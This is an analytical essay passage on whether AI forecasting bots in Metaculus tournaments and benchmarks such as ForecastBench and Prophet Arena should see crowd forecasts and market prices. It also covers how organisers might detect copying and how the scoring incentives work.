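If the bot team and the professionals give equal probabilities, the score is zero. In summer 2026 the bot team scored −0.26 on average, according to Wilson, very close to what copying the professionals' forecasts would produce. The result is interesting only because the bots could not see those forecasts.

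The secrecy doesn't stop both teams from using the same outside source. If a busy market gives an event an 85% chance and both teams trust it, they will both submit about 85% and score about zero against each other. This could explain some of the recent narrowing of the gap between bots and professionals, since bots have become better at research and prediction markets have grown. Metaculus could check by comparing the gap on questions that closely matched a market question with the gap on the others. If bots match the professionals only where a market price is available, they are further behind on the other questions than the average suggests.

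### Questions that also run somewhere else

Metaculus takes some of the questions for its bot tournaments from its main site, where people also forecast on them. For spring 2026, it planned to import most questions to compare the bots with the community prediction. For the summer, it announced a mix of imported questions and ones written for the tournament.

When a bot tournament imports a question, bots may be able to copy a forecast from the source. Metaculus dealt with this through timing in early 2025, when it reused 27 questions from its Quarterly Cup (now the Metaculus Cup), a tournament for people. People had three to seven days to forecast before the community prediction appeared, and the reused questions opened and closed for bots before then. Metaculus then compared the two groups' forecasts from just before the prediction appeared. The human crowd was ahead by 4.8 points per question,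 though 27 questions provide only weak evidence.

Timing can keep the community prediction from bots only if the question on the main site is new. If people have been forecasting on it for weeks, the prediction is already public, and the 2024 rule allowed bots to use it.

According to Metaculus, the community prediction would have finished second among the bots in the last quarter of 2024. The bot that did finish second won $4,477. A developer able to retrieve the community prediction for every question would have had little financial reason to build anything more complicated.

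Information can also leak from bots to human forecasters. In 2024 Metaculus published each bot's written reasoning only after the question closed. But some of the questions came from the Quarterly Cup, where people could still be forecasting on the same event, so they could read the reasoning and probabilities of dozens of bots before updating their own forecasts.

Metaculus can't hide market prices on other companies' websites, but it can ask questions that have no market. Its question writers largely avoid entertainment, which they say makes up most of the content on prediction markets. In 2024 they also modified existing questions, so a bot that found a related market might have had to adjust the market's price for a different deadline or wording.

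### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots on one leaderboard, unlike the bot tournament, which keeps them apart. The Cup is the site's most popular tournament for people, with about fifty questions a season. Bots can enter but can't win prizes, and Metaculus recommends the Cup to developers who want to compare their bots with people.

The Cup hides the community prediction from both people and bots when a question opens, then shows it to all of them a few days later. They can change their forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus has based the Cup's forecasting prize on scores averaged over time, so a forecast earns or loses points for as long as it stands.

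How long the community prediction is visible therefore matters. If a question is open for 30 days and Metaculus hides the community prediction for the first five, a bot could make its own forecast for those five days and copy the crowd for the other 25. Five sixths of its score on that question would come from copying.

An entrant could climb far up the leaderboard by copying the community prediction. In the first quarter of 2025, the community prediction would have come third out of 617, with 1,189 points. The better of Metaculus's own two simple bots, which used OpenAI's o1, came 25th with 307 points, so a copier would have overtaken it with just over a quarter of the community prediction's points. A late copier would probably get less than a proportional share, because other forecasters can also move towards the prediction once it is visible, and peer scores only reward forecasts that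 are better than the others.

Bots with access to crowd forecasts may not use them, however. Metaculus's other bot, which used GPT-4o, could in principle have read the same community predictions, but it finished 547th. Metaculus's simple bots get their research from a news service, and their prompt doesn't tell them to look for crowd forecasts.

Rankings in the Cup also depend a good deal on luck and persistence. One question, about which of Metaculus's two bots would finish higher, moved the o1 bot from 34th place to 25th. Metaculus points out that people score best when they forecast on every question and update often, which a program does automatically. Some of the 617 participants answered only one question.

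By 2026 bots were competing for first place. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot called laertes leading on 20 August with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places, the first time an AI had won.

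A bot that copied the 15% would have received a Brier score of 0.72 on that question. Crowds can be badly wrong even about their own website, though one surprise doesn't prove that 15% was a bad forecast.

Alexander cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people. The Cup is good evidence that the best AI systems can compete with skilled people when both have the same access to crowd forecasts, which is what matters to someone who only wants an accurate number. But the August lead was only forty points over fifty questions, less than one point per question, and a few different outcomes could have reversed it.

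The result is weaker evidence of how well these systems forecast without a crowd, because the ranking doesn't show how much they used the community prediction, if at all. The systems also had a small advantage over people here. The default community prediction leaves out bots, so a bot could use the combined judgement of its human competitors, who had no equivalent number for the bots.

The human forecasts in the comparison may also draw on AI, because Metaculus (2025) lets people use AI tools under its general competition rules as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding.

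Metaculus could learn much more from forecasts it already has. It could rank the Cup's participants by their forecasts just before the community prediction appeared, which is when it often calculates spot scores on the main site. A bot that still came first would have done so without copying the Cup's own crowd, although it might have used market prices. Metaculus could also compare each bot's last forecast before that moment with its next one. If the bots regularly jumped towards the community prediction when there was no news, that would be fairly strong evidence that they were using it.

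### Benchmarks that supply or withhold the price

ForecastBench has two leaderboards. On the baseline leaderboard, the Forecasting Research Institute tests language models without search or the crowd forecast. On the tournament leaderboard, outside teams can use search and other tools, and the question set includes the crowd forecast.

The baseline leaderboard can hide the market price from models because the institute controls the prompt and the models can't look anything up. A model may remember old forecasts from its training data, but it can't find the current price. If it had a search tool, it might find the price even when the prompt left it out.

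The tournament gives every entrant the freeze value, but a bot with search may also find a newer price, so the freeze value is only the minimum price information an entrant has.

The gap between the two leaderboards doesn't measure the value of the crowd forecast, because a tournament bot may also have better research, several models working together, and extra training.

Metaculus's model leaderboard falls between the two. Metaculus runs all major models with one fixed prompt on most of its open questions, so the models don't benefit from outside teams' engineering. But they usually receive a news summary from AskNews, which may include market prices quoted by journalists. This makes the leaderboard more realistic than ForecastBench's baseline, but less reliable as a test of blind forecasting.

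Prophet Arena supplies the most information, giving every model the same news items and Kalshi prices. No model can gain an advantage by finding a newer price or a better article, so differences in score should come mainly from how the models use what they are given. The organisers also know which price each model saw, so they can much more easily test whether the model added anything to it.

Prophet Arena can't show which model would do the best research, because a separate model has already done it. A good score also doesn't prove that a model understood the news, since Yang and colleagues found that market data alone gave almost the same accuracy.

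Foresight Arena's optional price tool is a sensible compromise because the log shows whether the model used it. However, a web search may still return the same price.

### What each policy is good for

The best reason to hide crowd forecasts is that we often need forecasts on questions that no crowd has forecast. A company that wants to know whether its own product will be ready by June can't look up a market price.

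Hiding the crowd forecast from the bots also keeps their forecasts separate from it, so an analyst can average the bots' forecasts and add the crowd's once at the end.

But hiding crowd forecasts and market prices makes a test less like ordinary forecasting. A professional who ignored a busy market on the exact question would be doing the job badly, and so would a bot. Metaculus's 2024 rule gave bots the resources that people already had, which is reasonable for a contest meant to compare the two. If people can check Polymarket and bots can't, a human win might only show that Polymarket is useful.

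Allowing crowd forecasts puts pressure on every entrant to use them, because peer scores are relative. Take 100 bots and an event with a true probability of 80%. Half of the bots find a market at 80 cents and copy it, while the other half do their own research and submit 60%. On average, a copier's log score is better by

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) = 0.092

or about 9.2 points after multiplying by 100. Each bot's peer score compares it with all 99 others, so the copiers expect about +4.6 points and the rest about −4.6. If everybody copies, they all score zero. But if one bot then stops copying and goes back to 60%, it expects to lose about 9.2 points. Checking markets can become compulsory for anyone who wants to win, even when it no longer gives anyone an advantage.

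When a tournament or benchmark supplies the market price, entrants no longer compete to find it. A student with one API key gets the same price as a company with a team of engineers, and neither has to write code to match questions with markets. That seems fairer than allowing prices but leaving everyone to find them.

If a tournament supplies the market price, an entrant can copy it and may rank above systems that did real work. Organisers need not withhold the price from everyone for this reason, because they can publish the score of a program that only copies it, as Dominus did with the Copier Line. Copying is a more serious problem when people quote a rank or a Brier score without this comparison, as they often do.

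A competition can also combine these policies. The Metaculus Cup hides the community prediction for a few days and then reveals it, so the same forecasters forecast under both conditions. A benchmark could isolate the price's effect by collecting a forecast, sending the bot the price, and collecting a second forecast a few minutes later. There would be almost no time for news in between, so the difference would mostly be due to the price. The first forecast would still not be fully blind to the price if the bot could search the web.

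### What organisers can enforce

A platform can easily enforce a policy of hiding its own data, without having to trust the bot makers. Metaculus controls who can open the professionals' tournament, and a bot can't retrieve a number that the server doesn't send.

Metaculus has some ways to investigate bots. In spring 2026, bot makers had to be willing to share their code or a description of it, and to let a staff member inspect the code. Each bot also had to publish its reasoning. These requirements help catch a person who types in forecasts by hand, but they would do much less to enforce a ban on outside crowd forecasts, since a market price can turn up in a bot's search results.

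Someone inspecting a bot's code would quickly find a request for Polymarket prices, but would see nothing suspicious in a request for a news summary, even if the summary quoted Polymarket every day. Blocking market domains would also miss prices quoted in news summaries. To catch them, Metaculus would have to save and read everything that each bot retrieved. With 111 outside bots and 297 scored questions in spring 2026, that could mean more than 30,000 sets of search results.

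Metaculus also lets entrants improve their bots during the season, so the version an inspector reads in June may not be the version that made the forecasts in February. In 2024 Metaculus asked prize winners to describe any significant updates, but these descriptions rely on the winners' memory and honesty.

A comment in which a bot mentions a market at 30% is good evidence that it saw the price, but leaving the market out proves very little. The model may have omitted a price it used, and language models can use information that their written reasoning rejects. A ban on using market prices, if enforced through published comments, would mostly catch bots whose comments disclosed their sources. Developers would soon learn to tell their bots not to mention prices, and everyone else would lose a useful record.

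A bot that matched dozens of market prices between 20% and 80% might justify a closer look. The matches alone couldn't justify disqualification, since a good bot with the same news should often agree with a good market. A developer who copied prices could also avoid detection by adding two percentage points to each one, with almost no loss of accuracy.

I think Metaculus was right to let bots read public forecasts in 2024. A ban would have been unfair to honest entrants and would not have produced blind forecasts. But the rule also lets owners get around the ban on influencing their bots with their own opinions, because an owner can turn an opinion into a public forecast. On a quiet play-money market, for example, an owner might move the price from 50% to 70% with a few trades. A bot that then reads the price has in effect received its owner's forecast through a permitted source.

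A bot's owner could even move the price the wrong way to mislead rival bots, since peer scores reward an entrant when the others do badly. This risk is hypothetical, and the 90-minute window makes such manipulation harder than it was in 2024, because the owner has to see the question, find the matching market and trade before the other bots have finished. Bot makers can protect themselves by giving little weight to markets with few traders or to prices that have just jumped without any news.

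Organisers who supply a price have a simpler task, which is to record that price and the market price when each forecast arrived. They can't force bots to use the supplied price or stop them from finding a newer one, but they don't need to. Most exchanges publish their price history, so organisers who didn't save the market price at the time can often recover it later.
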